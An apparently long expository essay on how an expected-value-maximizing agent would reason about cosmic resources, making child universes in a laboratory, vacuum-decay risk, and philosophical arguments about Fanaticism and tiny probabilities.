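Loeb's plan clearly takes fewer resources, but many agents don't need to concentrate matter. If an agent's utility is the number of happy lives, it makes no difference whether those lives can ever contact each other. The agent should send settlers to as many of the 20 billion reachable galaxies as it can and use the energy where it is. Sandberg and colleagues estimated that even at the best possible efficiency, only 7.7% of the mass in the region they considered would survive the trip home. Gathering matter makes sense for an agent that needs its resources in one place, for instance to run a single enormous computation.

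### Energy from black holes

Matter can release much more energy by falling into a black hole than by burning in a star. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that a typical star radiates only about 0.07% of its mass over its lifetime. When gas spirals into a black hole, friction heats it, and it radiates energy until it reaches the innermost stable orbit and falls in. According to general relativity, gas at that orbit around a black hole that does not spin has √(8/9), or 94.3%, of its original energy, so it has radiated the other 5.7%. A spinning black hole allows closer orbits, which raises the theoretical maximum to about 42%.

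Even the lower figure, about 10⁴⁶ joules for one solar mass, is about 84 times what the star would have given off as light. An agent that could extract this energy would lose little by letting the stars burn in the meantime. But dark matter and the thin gas between galaxies make up 98% of all matter, and Ord notes that both may be impossible to use, so the gain may apply to only the remaining 2%.

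Black holes may also be useful as places to put heat. One with a billion times the Sun's mass has a temperature of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ K, which is far colder than space is today. Sandberg and colleagues mention this option in a footnote, but it counts against their case for waiting, since an agent that could use such a black hole would not need to wait hundreds of billions of years for a colder place to put its heat.

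### What a delay costs

All of these projects require research, which takes time. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how much delay matters to someone who wants as many good lives as possible. Suppose the local supercluster has 10¹³ stars, each star could power 10⁴² computer operations per second, and simulating a human mind takes 10¹⁷ operations per second. The supercluster could then support 10³⁸ minds at once. If each lives for a century, every second of delay means about 10²⁹ fewer lives. Even if only biological humans count, with ten billion around each star, the loss is more than ten trillion lives per second.

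Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed, even though these numbers seem to call for the greatest possible hurry. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a short delay wastes only a tiny fraction of the total, while extinction wastes all of it. On this reasoning, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

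Ord's estimate that the reachable universe shrinks by one part in five billion a year supports this and is easy to check. If a sphere's radius is 16.5 billion light years and shrinks by one light year a year, the sphere loses 3 parts in 16.5 billion of its volume each year, or one in 5.5 billion. Ord (2020) used the same figure in *The precipice* to argue against "a grand strategy of haste".

Consider an agent that spends a million years on research before it sets out. It gives up 0.02% of everything it could have had, or one part in 5,000. If the research has a probability p of multiplying the value of what remains by m, the delay pays for itself when

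p × (m − 1) > 1/5,000.

| What the research might achieve | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| 1% more value from every galaxy | 1 in 50 |
| Twice as much value | 1 in 5,000 |
| 84 times as much (black holes instead of starlight) | 1 in 415,000 |
| 10³⁰ times as much (computing at the minimum temperature) | 1 in 5 × 10³³ |

An agent could accept the first two rows without anything like Fanaticism. Since the total appears on both sides of the comparison, the decision depends only on the proportion, even though the agent is giving up millions of galaxies.

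The example leaves out the danger of staying in one place. If a civilization confined to one planet has a one in a million chance of dying out each year, it has a 63% chance of dying out within a million years, which is far worse than losing 0.02% of the galaxies. The expected loss from extinction would be smaller than the loss of galaxies only if the annual risk were below one in five billion. The agent can avoid much of this danger by spreading out while it does the research and sending the results to the ships by radio. The probability p should then include only the extra chance of success from holding back the ships, which may be very small.

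### A finite limit on value

The agent eventually runs out of such improvements. *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?* (Sandberg and Manheim, 2021) argues that under known physics, any decision can affect only a finite amount of value.

The argument starts from the finite size of the reachable region, which limits its matter and energy. The Bekenstein bound limits how much information a region can hold, given its radius and energy, and for the reachable universe the limit is about 8 × 10¹²¹ bits. The region can therefore be in only a finite number of distinguishable states, so any ranking of those states has a best one, a finite number of steps above the worst.

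Someone might object that some goods are infinitely better than others, for instance that no number of bananas is worth a human life. Sandberg and Manheim reply that the Milky Way has enough mass for at most 2 × 10⁴³ bananas. If we value each banana at 1 and a life at one more than that maximum, finite numbers lead to the same choices, at least when the outcomes are certain.

The limit would constrain economic growth quite soon by cosmic standards. Growth of 2% a year for 100,000 years would make the world economy 10⁸⁶⁰ times larger. Sandberg and Manheim calculated that even if people instantly turned the whole mass of the Milky Way into human beings who each produced $1 million a year, the return on everything humanity could invest today would average only 0.08% a year over those 100,000 years.

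An agent with unbounded utility would still want more, so its attention turns to the chance that known physics is wrong.

Sandberg and Manheim admit that they cannot refute this objection but give reasons to doubt it. New theories usually build on old ones, as Einstein's account of gravity built on Newton's. They have also tended to add limits. Relativity forbids motions that Newton allowed, and quantum mechanics restricts what anyone can measure. An error in current physics might therefore leave the cap in place or lower it. These are good reasons for a low probability, but Sandberg and Manheim agree that it should not be zero.

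They also question whether such a small chance should guide decisions. A common defence of maximizing expected value is that gains and losses average out over many similar bets, but a bet on which laws of physics hold cannot be repeated. This is a reasonable objection to someone who maximizes expected money or lives because doing so gives better results in the long run. It gives no reason to change course to an agent that already maximizes expected utility, since such an agent weighs single bets the same way as repeated ones.

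Another suggestion is to ignore any probability so low that no possible evidence could convince the agent that the event had happened. Sandberg and Manheim derive a threshold of about 1 in 10 to the power of 4 × 10¹²² from the number of quantum states of the visible universe. Wilkinson's 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ is far above that. Any probability a physicist would seriously give to new laws is also far above it, since people would soon be convinced by a public demonstration of a machine that broke the known laws.

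The remaining factor is the agent's own probabilities. Here, "one cap" means everything known physics allows. Suppose the agent gives a probability of 1 in 10⁷ to physics that would yield 10 extra caps, 1 in 10⁸ to physics that would yield 100, 1 in 10⁹ to physics that would yield 1,000, and so on. Each possibility adds a millionth of a cap to the expected utility, so the total is infinite, as in the St Petersburg game. If the probabilities instead fall by a factor of 100 at each step, to 1 in 10⁸, 1 in 10¹⁰, 1 in 10¹² and so on, the total is only about a ten-millionth of a cap. If delay loses one part in five billion per year, that total would justify a delay of at most 550 years, even if research were sure to find and exploit whatever new physics exists.

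Sandberg and Manheim's limit therefore settles the matter only for an agent that assigns exactly zero probability to other physics. No observation could change such an agent's mind. If an agent's probabilities instead shrink fast enough as the payoffs grow, it may still fund some research into new physics, but the possible payoffs no longer justify unlimited spending. It is a separate dispute whether the agent has any good reason to let its probabilities shrink this way.

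An agent with unbounded utility would have to consider the possibility that dark energy is usable. Sandberg and colleagues treat it as unusable in principle. But if its density stays constant, the total amount grows as space expands, and Ord points out that dark energy would dwarf every other source if we could extract it. In their conclusion, Sandberg and Manheim acknowledge the general problem that any chance their argument is wrong makes the expected value infinite.

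## Making a new universe in a laboratory

Sandberg and Manheim's limit on value covers only what a decision can affect in our own universe, so an agent might get around it by creating another universe. Physicists have studied this possibility since the 1980s and call the result a child (or baby) universe, a new expanding region of space that pinches off from ours and loses contact with it.

The idea comes from inflation, the theory that our universe expanded exponentially in its first instants. Without inflation, making the visible universe as it was one second after the Big Bang would take about 10⁸⁹ photons, 10⁷⁹ protons and a total mass ten billion times that of the visible universe today. With inflation, Guth wrote in *Can A Man-Made Universe Be Achieved by Quantum Tunneling*, the only ingredient needed is a tiny region of false vacuum, a high-energy state of empty space.

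### How a bubble becomes a universe

In a false vacuum, a field that fills space is stuck above its lowest energy, like a ball resting on a high plateau. Space where the field has reached its lowest energy is a true vacuum. If a region of false vacuum grows, its density ρ stays the same. Guth showed what follows by imagining a chamber of false vacuum closed by a piston. Pulling the piston out by a volume ΔV adds energy ρc²ΔV to the chamber, and this energy must come from whoever is pulling. The false vacuum therefore resists like a strong suction, with a pressure p of −ρc². In general relativity pressure has gravity too, and the pull that slows an expansion is proportional to

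ρ + 3p/c² = ρ − 3ρ = −2ρ.

Because the result is negative, gravity pushes outward and the region expands exponentially. It can become 10²⁵ times wider in about 10⁻³² seconds. The energy inside grows enormously, but negative gravitational energy offsets the increase, so the total does not change.

A child universe would form in five steps:

1. Someone compresses or heats matter until a small bubble of it enters a false vacuum.
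2. The bubble is so dense that it bends space into a wormhole, a throat with our universe on one side and the bubble on the other.
3. The true vacuum outside has a higher pressure than the bubble and pushes on its wall. In ordinary space this would crush the bubble. On the far side of the throat, the same push makes it grow, and it expands by creating new space instead of taking ours.
4. The throat closes. McCabe (2018), in *How to create a universe*, compares the bubble to a raindrop that hangs from a gable, stretches and falls.
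5. The false vacuum decays into hot particles, and the new universe continues with a Big Bang of its own. On our side there is only a tiny black hole.

The region needed to start a new universe is surprisingly small and light. *From Black Holes to Baby Universes* (Ansoldi, Merali and Guendelman, 2018) gives the standard figures for inflation at an energy of 10¹⁴ GeV (a proton's mass is about 1 GeV) as a radius of about 10⁻²⁴ cm and a mass of about 10 kg. These figures are rough, and other estimates put the mass nearer 100 kg. The difficulty is the density, about 10⁷⁴ grams per cubic centimetre, or around 10⁶⁰ times that of an atomic nucleus.

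The maker should also stay far away, because small black holes evaporate by emitting Hawking radiation. A 10 kg black hole would last about 10⁻¹³ seconds and release 9 × 10¹⁷ joules, about as much as a 200-megaton bomb.

### Why classical physics forbids it

Edward Farhi and Guth proved in *An Obstacle to Creating a Universe in the Laboratory* (1987) that the recipe cannot work under classical physics. They adapted a theorem by Roger Penrose, which shows that matter collapsing fast enough must end in a singularity, where density becomes infinite and the equations fail. The theorem also applies backwards in time, so a region expanding fast enough must have begun in a singularity. Any bubble large enough to inflate expands that fast, so it would have to begin in one too. Our universe may have started from a singularity, but Guth noted that none seems to be available now for making another.

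The proof covers only spherical bubbles, though Farhi and Guth suspected that other shapes would not help. It also assumes that no light ray meets negative energy, which holds for almost all classical matter. Quantum fields can violate this assumption, but perhaps not over a large enough region.

A bubble below the critical mass of about 10 kg needs no singularity. It grows to a maximum size and then collapses, because an energy barrier separates it from the larger bubbles that expand forever. Farhi, Guth and Guven proposed in *Is it possible to create a universe in the laboratory* (1990) that such a bubble could cross the barrier by quantum tunnelling, in which particles pass through barriers they lack the energy to get over.

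### The odds of tunnelling

Guth's rough estimate of the probability is e^(−B), where B is about 1/(Gχ²). G is the gravitational constant and χ is the rate at which the false vacuum expands, in units that set the speed of light and the quantum constant ħ to 1. Since χ² is proportional to the density, which is proportional to the fourth power of the energy scale E, this gives

B ≈ (3/8π) × (E_P / E)⁴,

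where E_P is the Planck energy, 1.2 × 10¹⁹ GeV, at which quantum effects on gravity become strong. The critical mass falls as the square of E.

| Energy scale | Critical mass | B | Chance per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ GeV | 10 kg | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 to the power of 10¹⁹ |
| 10¹⁶ GeV | 1 g | 3 × 10¹¹ | 1 in 10 to the power of 10¹¹ |
| 10¹⁸ GeV | 0.1 mg | 2,600 | 1 in 10¹¹⁰⁰ |

Guth considered the odds of making a universe in a laboratory at 10¹⁴ GeV equivalent to zero, but thought success might be possible close to the Planck energy. Even Wilkinson's odds of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ would require about 2 × 10¹⁸ GeV. Linde, in *Hard Art of the Universe Creation* (1992), used a different method and also found that lower energies make the task harder, because they require a larger bubble. He concluded that the chance is worth considering only if the laboratory can get close to the Planck temperature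 and certain particles are very heavy or interact very strongly.

It is also unclear whether the tunnelling can happen. Farhi, Guth and Guven could not find an ordinary spacetime that connects the small bubble to the large one, so they had to use a generalized object they called a pseudomanifold. They thought it unlikely that the process is forbidden, because they knew of no conservation law that would forbid it. Another group got the same probability by a different method. But Aguirre and Johnson (2005), in *Dynamics and instability of false vacuum bubbles*, doubted that the tunnelling can occur. Sakai, Nakao and colleagues (2006), in *The universe out of a monopole in the laboratory?*, point out that a small bubble collapses as soon as it forms, so it has almost no time to tunnel.

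Susskind (2021), in *Three Impossible Theories*, has a more fundamental objection. Suppose Bob surrounds the sleeping Alice with a shell of matter, and she wakes up inside a child universe. The region she can observe used to have an entropy of about 10¹²⁰ and now has far less. The second law of thermodynamics allows such a drop only with a probability of about

e^(−(S_before − S_after)),

or roughly e to the power of −10¹²⁰. The tunnelling formula gives a vastly higher probability, which does not depend on the entropy of the universe Alice left. Susskind concludes that either the tunnelling calculation is wrong or the second law does not apply in this way to the region an observer can see. He admits that his assumption about such regions is a conjecture, with much less support than the similar claim about black holes. An agent should therefore give some weight to both estimates. Its overall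 odds are then close to the higher one, multiplied by the chance that Susskind is wrong.

### Starting from a magnetic monopole

The other main proposal uses a magnetic monopole and avoids tunnelling. Some theories that unify the forces of nature predict monopoles, which are heavy particles with only a north or only a south pole. Sakai and colleagues calculated that if an experimenter dropped enough mass onto a stable monopole, the monopole's interior could start to inflate by a purely classical process. The new universe would still have a singularity in its past, but the singularity would not be in the experimenter's past, so the experimenter would not have to supply one.

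But the experimenter would need a monopole, and physicists have not found any. Guth gives their likely mass as about 10¹⁶ GeV. The Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful accelerator, reaches about 14,000 GeV, almost a trillion times too little to make one.

*Stability, Singularities and Mass Thresholds in Child Universe Production* (Ansoldi, Guendelman and Shilon, 2007) describes a model that removes the minimum mass, so that a universe could come from almost empty space. The model requires a bubble wall covered with strings (thin threads of energy) whose combined tension exceeds the Planck scale, which is no easier to arrange.

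Present accelerators are far too weak to make a universe, unless gravity is much stronger at short distances than it seems. Some versions of string theory allow this, and Ansoldi, Merali and Guendelman mention a claim that accelerators planned for the coming decades might then be powerful enough. Even if experimenters succeeded, they might not know it, because a child universe looks from outside like an ordinary microscopic black hole. One proposal for telling the two apart is that they would give off Hawking radiation at different rates.

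### Is there room for anything inside?

A recent debate in quantum gravity seems to cast doubt on the payoff. A child universe that has separated from its parent is closed, meaning that its space is finite and has no edge. *Helping observers in closed universes reach their full potential* (2025) lists several lines of evidence that a closed universe has only one possible quantum state. A system with N distinguishable states can store log₂ N bits, so a system with one state stores none. Taken literally, this would mean that a universe full of happy lives is no different from an empty one.

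The claim comes mainly from holography, which uses a quantum theory on a region's boundary to describe gravity inside it. A closed universe has no boundary. *Observers, α-parameters, and the Hartle-Hawking state* (2026) shows how, in one version of holography, any two states of a closed universe are the same state. In a rival theory that treats whole universes somewhat like particles, a closed universe has many states.

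Much of the recent work interprets a closed universe's single state as a fact about outside observers. According to *The Baby Universe is Fine and the CFT Knows It* (2025), it means that an external observer cannot distinguish one closed universe from another. *It from Bit* (2026) argues further that no observer can watch closed universes come and go from outside, though observers inside still find that ordinary quantum mechanics works. In the model in *Closed Universe, Quantum Entanglement and Observers* (2026), adding an observer gives the closed universe more than one state. *Emergent Closed Universes in Symmetric Orbifold CFTs* (2026) identifies a closed universe with information that simple measurements from outside do not detect.

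These are simplified models, and none of them describes a universe made in a laboratory. The literal reading also conflicts with what we observe if our own universe is closed, because it clearly contains people whose lives differ. The debate therefore gives an agent little reason to think that a child universe would be empty, but it does suggest that the agent might never be able to confirm that the child universe exists. In the model from *Helping observers in closed universes reach their full potential*, an outside observer can describe the same measurements equally well with or without a closed universe.

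### What the maker gets

Linde found almost no practical use for a new universe apart from crushing trash. Its maker cannot draw energy from it, since that would violate conservation of energy. Nobody can move there either, because it starts out microscopic and extremely dense, and by the time it is habitable it is out of reach. An agent that wants resources or experiences for itself therefore has no reason to pay for the research.

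Many other agents would have a reason to make a new universe. In Reducing Suffering's *lab universes creating infinite suffering*, Brian Tomasik argues that agents often pursue goals about the world as they understand it, whether or not they will see the results. A machine built to maximize paperclips would count paperclips in other universes. A machine built to keep the United States dominant in this galaxy might not care what happens in them. Totalism counts lives in other universes even if the maker will never meet them.

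Even to the paperclip machine, though, a child universe is worth much less than the same amount of space here. The machine can't send factories there, so the only paperclips would be those the inhabitants happen to make.

The prize can still make up for terrible odds, because it grows exponentially. Suppose the amount of value is proportional to volume. At Guth's rate, volume grows by a factor of 10⁷⁵ every 10⁻³² seconds. To offset odds of 1 in 10 to the power of 10¹⁹, inflation would have to last

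(10¹⁹ / 75) × 10⁻³² ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ seconds.

With Susskind's odds, the false vacuum would have to last about 10⁷⁸ years. Nobody knows whether one could survive for either length of time, but Guth saw no upper limit on how much inflation can occur. An agent that values volume in this way can't dismiss the project just because the tunnelling probability is tiny. It also has to estimate how likely each duration is, and its conclusion depends almost entirely on those guesses.

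In many models, inflation never stops everywhere, so one child universe would produce infinitely many more. But in these models, nature is probably already producing universes. Tomasik quotes Guth, who wrote in 1997 that eternal inflation multiplies universes on timescales as short as 10⁻³⁷ seconds, so laboratories could never match that rate. Tomasik also quotes a reply from Carl Shulman, who doubts that adding to an infinite collection changes anything except perhaps the proportions of different kinds of universe. Any project with an infinite payoff faces the problem of whether more of an infinite good is better.

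### Choosing what the new universe contains

The maker of a new universe would have very little control over the result, because inflation stretches away every local detail of the starting conditions. Linde imagined writing a message on the surface of the new universe, and found that its inhabitants would live in the corner of a single letter for billions of billions of years.

Linde found one way the maker of a universe might leave a message in it, through its laws of physics. The underlying theory may allow many kinds of vacuum, each with its own particle masses and forces, and the maker might be able to select one by choosing the right temperature, pressure and external fields. A common estimate is that string theory allows 10⁵⁰⁰ vacuums. Choosing one of these would convey log₂ 10⁵⁰⁰, or about 1,660 bits, enough for roughly 200 characters of text at 8 bits each. Linde joked that the strange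 particle masses in our own universe might be the work of a "physicist hacker".

Choosing the physical laws might determine whether stars and chemistry can exist, but it would not determine whether the inhabitants are happy or make paperclips.

The method also works only if inflation starts at a fairly low energy. Linde expected inflation at high energies to go on forever and produce regions with every possible vacuum, which would erase the maker's choice. But the odds of making a universe are best at high energies, so the maker has to trade control over the new universe for a better chance of creating one.

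### Suffering as well as goods

Tomasik mainly worries that a laboratory universe would contain terrible suffering. If it led to infinitely many universes with randomly set starting conditions, every possible history would occur infinitely often, including histories with the Holocaust. He thinks this makes the project wrong on several ethical views, such as the view that creating a miserable life is worse than failing to create a happy one. In his online poll of about 100 people, 37 favoured creating such universes and 62 did not.

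Some of the physicists involved are less troubled. In an article Tomasik quotes, the writer Zeeya Merali put the question to Eduardo Guendelman, who compared making a universe to having a child who will know both pain and joy. Nobuyuki Sakai told her that society should worry about it eventually, but that any such experiment is decades away. Guendelman's comparison leaves out an important difference, since the maker of a universe can't look after it the way parents can look after their children.

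In a simple model, the expected value of an attempt is

chance of success × size of the universe × average value per unit of size.

Only the last factor can be negative. If it is, a larger universe is worse, and the argument that seemed to favour the research instead favours spending resources to prevent the research. A totalist must therefore estimate whether life in an average universe is good overall, with only our own planet as evidence. The paperclip machine doesn't face this problem, because the number of paperclips in a universe can't be negative.

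### Vacuum decay and the chance of losing everything

Making a child universe is different from vacuum decay, which would destroy our own. Our vacuum may itself be false, meaning that the Higgs field, which gives many particles their mass, could drop to a lower-energy state. If a large enough bubble of that state formed anywhere, it would spread through existing space. Ansoldi, Merali and Guendelman describe the two processes as different outcomes of tunnelling.

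| | Child universe | Vacuum decay |
|---|---|---|
| Energy inside the bubble | Higher than outside | Lower than outside |
| Where the bubble grows | In new space beyond a wormhole | In our space, at nearly the speed of light |
| What happens here | A tiny black hole remains | Matter as we know it becomes impossible |

McCabe explains that a child universe could not swallow the laboratory, even if the bubble formed outside a black hole, because the higher pressure around the bubble would push its wall inward. MIT's *Alan H. Guth '69, PhD '72* also states that the new universe would not endanger ours.

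The experiment might still be dangerous, since equipment that could create a false vacuum might also disturb the Higgs field. According to Scientific American's *The Quantum Bubble That Could Destroy the Universe*, physicists' best estimates are that natural vacuum decay is extremely unlikely. The essay *Destroying the universe* concludes that nobody could trigger it deliberately through the Higgs field. But the question is open enough that *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (Stone, Saleh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed experts about it. Cosmic rays with more energy than any accelerator can produce have struck stars and planets for billions of years, which is good evidence that today's machines are safe. This is much weaker evidence that an experiment at 10¹⁴ GeV would be safe, because that is more energy than astronomers have seen in any cosmic ray.

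A very small risk can reverse the decision. Let one cap be the value of everything the agent could achieve in our universe. Suppose an attempt means giving up 10⁻¹⁵ caps and has a 1 in 10¹² chance of making a child universe worth one cap.

- With no risk of decay: 10⁻¹² − 10⁻¹⁵ ≈ +10⁻¹² caps
- With a 1 in 10¹¹ risk of decay: 10⁻¹² − 10⁻¹⁵ − 10⁻¹¹ ≈ −9 × 10⁻¹² caps

The first agent should go ahead and the second should not. Repeated attempts don't help the second agent, because if each has a chance p of success and q of disaster, the probability that success comes first is p/(p + q), which here is 1 in 11. At the tunnelling odds for 10¹⁸ GeV, that probability would be about 1 in 10¹⁰⁸⁹.

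A prize of 100 caps would make the attempt worthwhile again. With an infinite prize, the agent would go ahead even if disaster were 99% likely, provided it treated the loss of our universe as finite. Anyone who finds Dyson's wager hard to accept should find this gamble much harder to accept, because the donor in Dyson's wager risks only $2,000 and the life it could have saved.

An agent with finite stakes can greatly reduce the risk of vacuum decay by waiting. Decay spreads no faster than light, so it can't reach galaxies that the expansion of space has carried out of range. On Ord's figures, an accident today could eventually destroy all 20 billion reachable galaxies, but in 150 billion years it could destroy only our Local Group. An agent that had settled the other galaxies by then would risk less than three billionths of the total. A child universe started then could be just as large,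 so there is little reason to run the experiment sooner. The theoretical work carries no risk of vacuum decay and can begin now, starting with the question of whether the experiment could trigger it.

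## Trading a sure gain for ever smaller chances of more

Few people would accept a single trade of a sure gain for a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of a larger one. But an agent can reach such odds through a series of small trades that each look favorable.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but has a 0.1% chance of failing. The person accepts. The devil then offers 100 years if he can cut the chance that the ticket works by another 0.1%, then 1,000 years on the same terms, and so on. The person makes 50,000 trades in an hour and dies that night.

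After n trades, the ticket works with probability 0.999ⁿ. This falls to one in a million when

n = ln(1,000,000) / −ln(0.999) ≈ 13,809.

| Trades | Chance that the ticket works | Happy years if it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Certain | 1 |
| 693 | 1 in 2 | 10⁶⁹³ |
| 13,809 | 1 in a million | 10 to the power of 13,809 |
| 50,000 | 1 in 5 × 10²¹ | 10 to the power of 50,000 |
| 230,144 | 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ | 10 to the power of 230,144 |

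Each trade multiplies the expected number of years by 10 × 0.999, or 9.99, so an agent that maximizes expected years will accept every one. Most people feel the agent should have stopped somewhere, but find it hard to say which trade was the mistake.

Real physics would not allow such even steps. Ord's figures for the reachable universe imply a limit of about 10⁹² years of human experience. A genie who had to obey known physics would run out of prizes after about 91 trades, when the ticket still had a 91% chance of working. The next prize would require undiscovered physics, so the probability would fall by far more than 0.1%. The chain therefore tests the rule a funder would be relying on, that a big enough prize can make up for worse odds, rather than describing how the funder would get from safe projects to wild ones.

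### The three-way choice

The paradox needs only two assumptions:

- **Trading:** for any prize and any chance of winning it, some bigger prize would be better even if the chance were 0.1% lower.
- **Transitivity:** if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Trading guarantees that the genie always has an attractive offer to make. Since 0.999ⁿ eventually falls below any positive number, he can bring the chance as close to zero as he likes. Transitivity then makes the last ticket better than the first. The same steps work from any sure gain, so the two assumptions imply Fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas call "recklessness".

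Anyone who rejects Fanaticism has to give up one of the two assumptions. Giving up Trading means that at some point the woman should refuse a 0.1% cut in her chances, no matter how much the genie increases the prize. Beckstead and Thomas call this "timidity". The genie could instead use cuts of 0.0001% and make more trades, so a timid agent must refuse some trade no matter how small the cuts are.

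If she gives up transitivity, she can prefer each ticket to the one before it and still prefer the first ticket to the last. This accurately describes many people's reactions, but it is a poor guide to action. If she accepts each trade, she still ends up with the useless ticket. If the genie then offers to sell her the original ticket back, she will buy it, and he can repeat the same trades.

Wilkinson accepts Fanaticism, partly because he distrusts our intuitions about small chances. In studies he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in a million, and people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These are clearly mistakes, but they show only that people wrongly ignore chances of 1%. Someone could correct that error and still think it reasonable to ignore a chance of 1 in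 10¹⁰⁰.

### Why ancient Egypt might matter

Wilkinson's stronger argument is that a non-fanatic's choices can depend on irrelevant facts about the distant past. *Egyptology and Fanaticism* (2024) presents a version adapted from Beckstead and Thomas.

Suppose a non-fanatic would refuse to swap a 50% chance of a million happy lives for a 49.95% chance of any larger number. She must refuse some trade like this, and the exact figures don't matter. She now has to choose between a big project and a small one. She also doesn't know whether a million happy people once lived in a lost Egyptian city, and her uncertainty about the city happens to line up with her uncertainty about the projects:

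| Happy lives | 49.95% chance | 0.05% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost city, whatever she does | 1 million | 0 | 0 |
| Big project alone | 1 trillion | 0 | 0 |
| Small project alone | 0 | 1 million | 0 |
| Big project plus city | 1 trillion + 1 million | 0 | 0 |
| Small project plus city | 1 million | 1 million | 0 |

If she considers only the projects, the big one is clearly better, because it has 999 times the chance of creating a million times as many lives. But if she ranks outcomes by all the lives that ever exist, she has to include the city. The small project then gives a 50% chance of a million lives, and the big one gives a 49.95% chance of slightly more than a trillion. This is the trade she refuses, so she can no longer say that the big project is better. If archaeologists proved that the city had never existed, she would go back to preferring the big project, although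 nothing she does could affect the city.

The Egyptian argument assumes separability, the principle that adding the same unaffected events to two options never changes which is better. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) showed that fanatics can't accept this principle in full, because it leads to contradictions in gambles with infinitely many possible prizes, like the St Petersburg game. A fanatic can restrict separability to gambles with finitely many outcomes, and the argument still works. But Russell asks what could justify the restriction, since the reason for believing the restricted principle seems to support the full one equally well. He remains undecided about Fanaticism.

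Wilkinson replied in 2024 that the argument can survive if its premises are stated more carefully. He has a good case, since the table has only three columns and no infinities, and the non-fanatic's change of mind looks just as odd whatever happens in the St Petersburg game. But Russell did show that fanatics, too, have to let distant events matter in some cases, so the argument is weaker against non-fanatics than it first appears.

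Wilkinson also gives a version in which the ancient events are uncorrelated with the choice. He sets it in the Indus Valley, about which historians know even less. If the agent is uncertain enough about how much value existed there, then once this background is added to both options, the long shot is at least as likely as the sure gain to reach any given total. Under almost every decision theory, she should then choose the long shot. Yet she knows that if she spent years studying the Indus Valley, she would end up preferring the sure gain, whatever she discovered.

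According to Wilkinson, the philosopher Christian Tarsney has argued that we are this uncertain, because nobody knows how many inhabited planets there are. If so, even people who reject Fanaticism should often accept long shots with odds of one in a billion, and probably much longer ones. Many proposals for physics research fall within that range, but the chance of making a universe at an energy of 10¹⁴ GeV is certainly too small.

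### A rescue at long odds

Kowalczyk's *Saving Fanaticism* gives an argument that does not mention distant events. A volcano threatens one person on a small island and four people on a large one. A rescue boat can certainly reach the small island but has only a one in three chance of reaching the large one.

Suppose nobody knows who is on which island, so that each of the five people is equally likely to be the one on the small island. If the boat goes to the small island, each person has a 1/5, or 3/15, chance of rescue. If it goes to the large island, each has a 4/5 × 1/3, or 4/15, chance. Everyone therefore has a better chance if the captain tries the large island. Learning who is on each island should not change which choice is better, because it doesn't matter morally who is saved.

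The same reasoning works at any odds. With one person on the small island, two million on the large one and a one in a million chance of getting there, each person's chance of rescue is still twice as high if the boat heads for the large island. Kowalczyk's premises don't require anyone to trade a sure benefit for a small chance of a larger one, since each person only compares a smaller chance of survival with a larger chance of survival.

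This is a strong argument for a limited form of Fanaticism, but it is hard to extend to exotic physics because it depends on comparing the interests of people who already exist. In Dyson's wager, nearly everyone who would benefit from success would exist only if it happened, so the donor has no fixed group whose chances of survival to compare.

### Nobody can refuse every long shot

Tarsney (2023) points out in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that real long shots usually make a possible outcome slightly more likely, and seldom turn an impossibility into a tiny chance. A voter might raise a candidate's chance of winning from 50% to very slightly more, and a research grant might slightly raise the chance that anyone ever finds the physics in question. Someone who thinks it foolish to give up a lot for a tiny chance will presumably think it just as foolish to give up a lot for a tiny change in a moderate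 chance.

But no consistent agent can refuse all such offers. Suppose an agent always prefers one extra happy life for certain to any 0.1% shift in probability between two outcomes, however different they are. It owns a lottery with 1,000 equally likely tickets, each of which would create 1,001 lives. Someone offers to add one life to every ticket if the agent lets one ticket lose 1,001. The agent accepts, because only 0.1% of the probability moves to a much worse outcome. It then accepts the same offer for each of the other tickets. After 1,000 steps, every ticket has gained 1,000 lives and lost 1,001, so the agent has exchanged a certain 1,001 lives for a certain 1,000.

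Tarsney concludes that people who dislike Fanaticism should allow gaps in their preferences, so that they rank neither the long shot nor the sure gain above the other. This is consistent, but it doesn't help a donor much, since either choice would then be acceptable. People who want a definite reason to turn down the genie usually ignore small probabilities or put a ceiling on utility. Because both methods avoid cycles like the one above, anyone who uses them must still accept some long shots.

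Ordinary risk aversion doesn't rule out Fanaticism by itself. On the standard account, being risk-averse means that each extra unit of a good adds less utility than the one before, which rules out Fanaticism only if utility also has a ceiling. In the leading alternative, by the philosopher Lara Buchak, a cautious agent might treat a one in a million chance as if it were one in a trillion, but a prize a million times larger would offset that.

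### Ignoring small probabilities

The idea of treating very small chances as zero goes back at least to a 1714 letter by Nicolaus Bernoulli. Bradley Monton and Nick Smith have defended it recently, although Wilkinson notes that the version Smith prefers is compatible with Fanaticism.

Smith argues that no one can calculate with perfect precision, so a decision rule must allow a margin of error. If agents may ignore outcomes with a probability of zero, they may therefore also ignore those with a probability below some small number ε. Wilkinson replies that this new rule would need a margin of error too. Agents could then ignore outcomes with a probability below 2ε, then below 3ε, and eventually outcomes of any probability.

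Monton's reason is that we live only once, and not long enough to repeat a one in a billion gamble until it succeeds. Wilkinson answers that many agents face moral decisions like this, so the gains can average out across them. If a billion agents each take an independent one in a billion chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. But at odds of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, the same chance would require around 10¹⁰⁰ agents. Wilkinson thinks the universe plausibly contains infinitely many, but a reader who doubts this has good reason to side with Monton about the longest odds.

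The rule is not much help against the genie. If the woman ignores chances below one in a million, she accepts 13,808 trades before refusing one, and by then she is almost certain to die that night. Only a very high threshold would save her, but with a threshold of 10% she would also ignore a 9% risk of a fatal accident.

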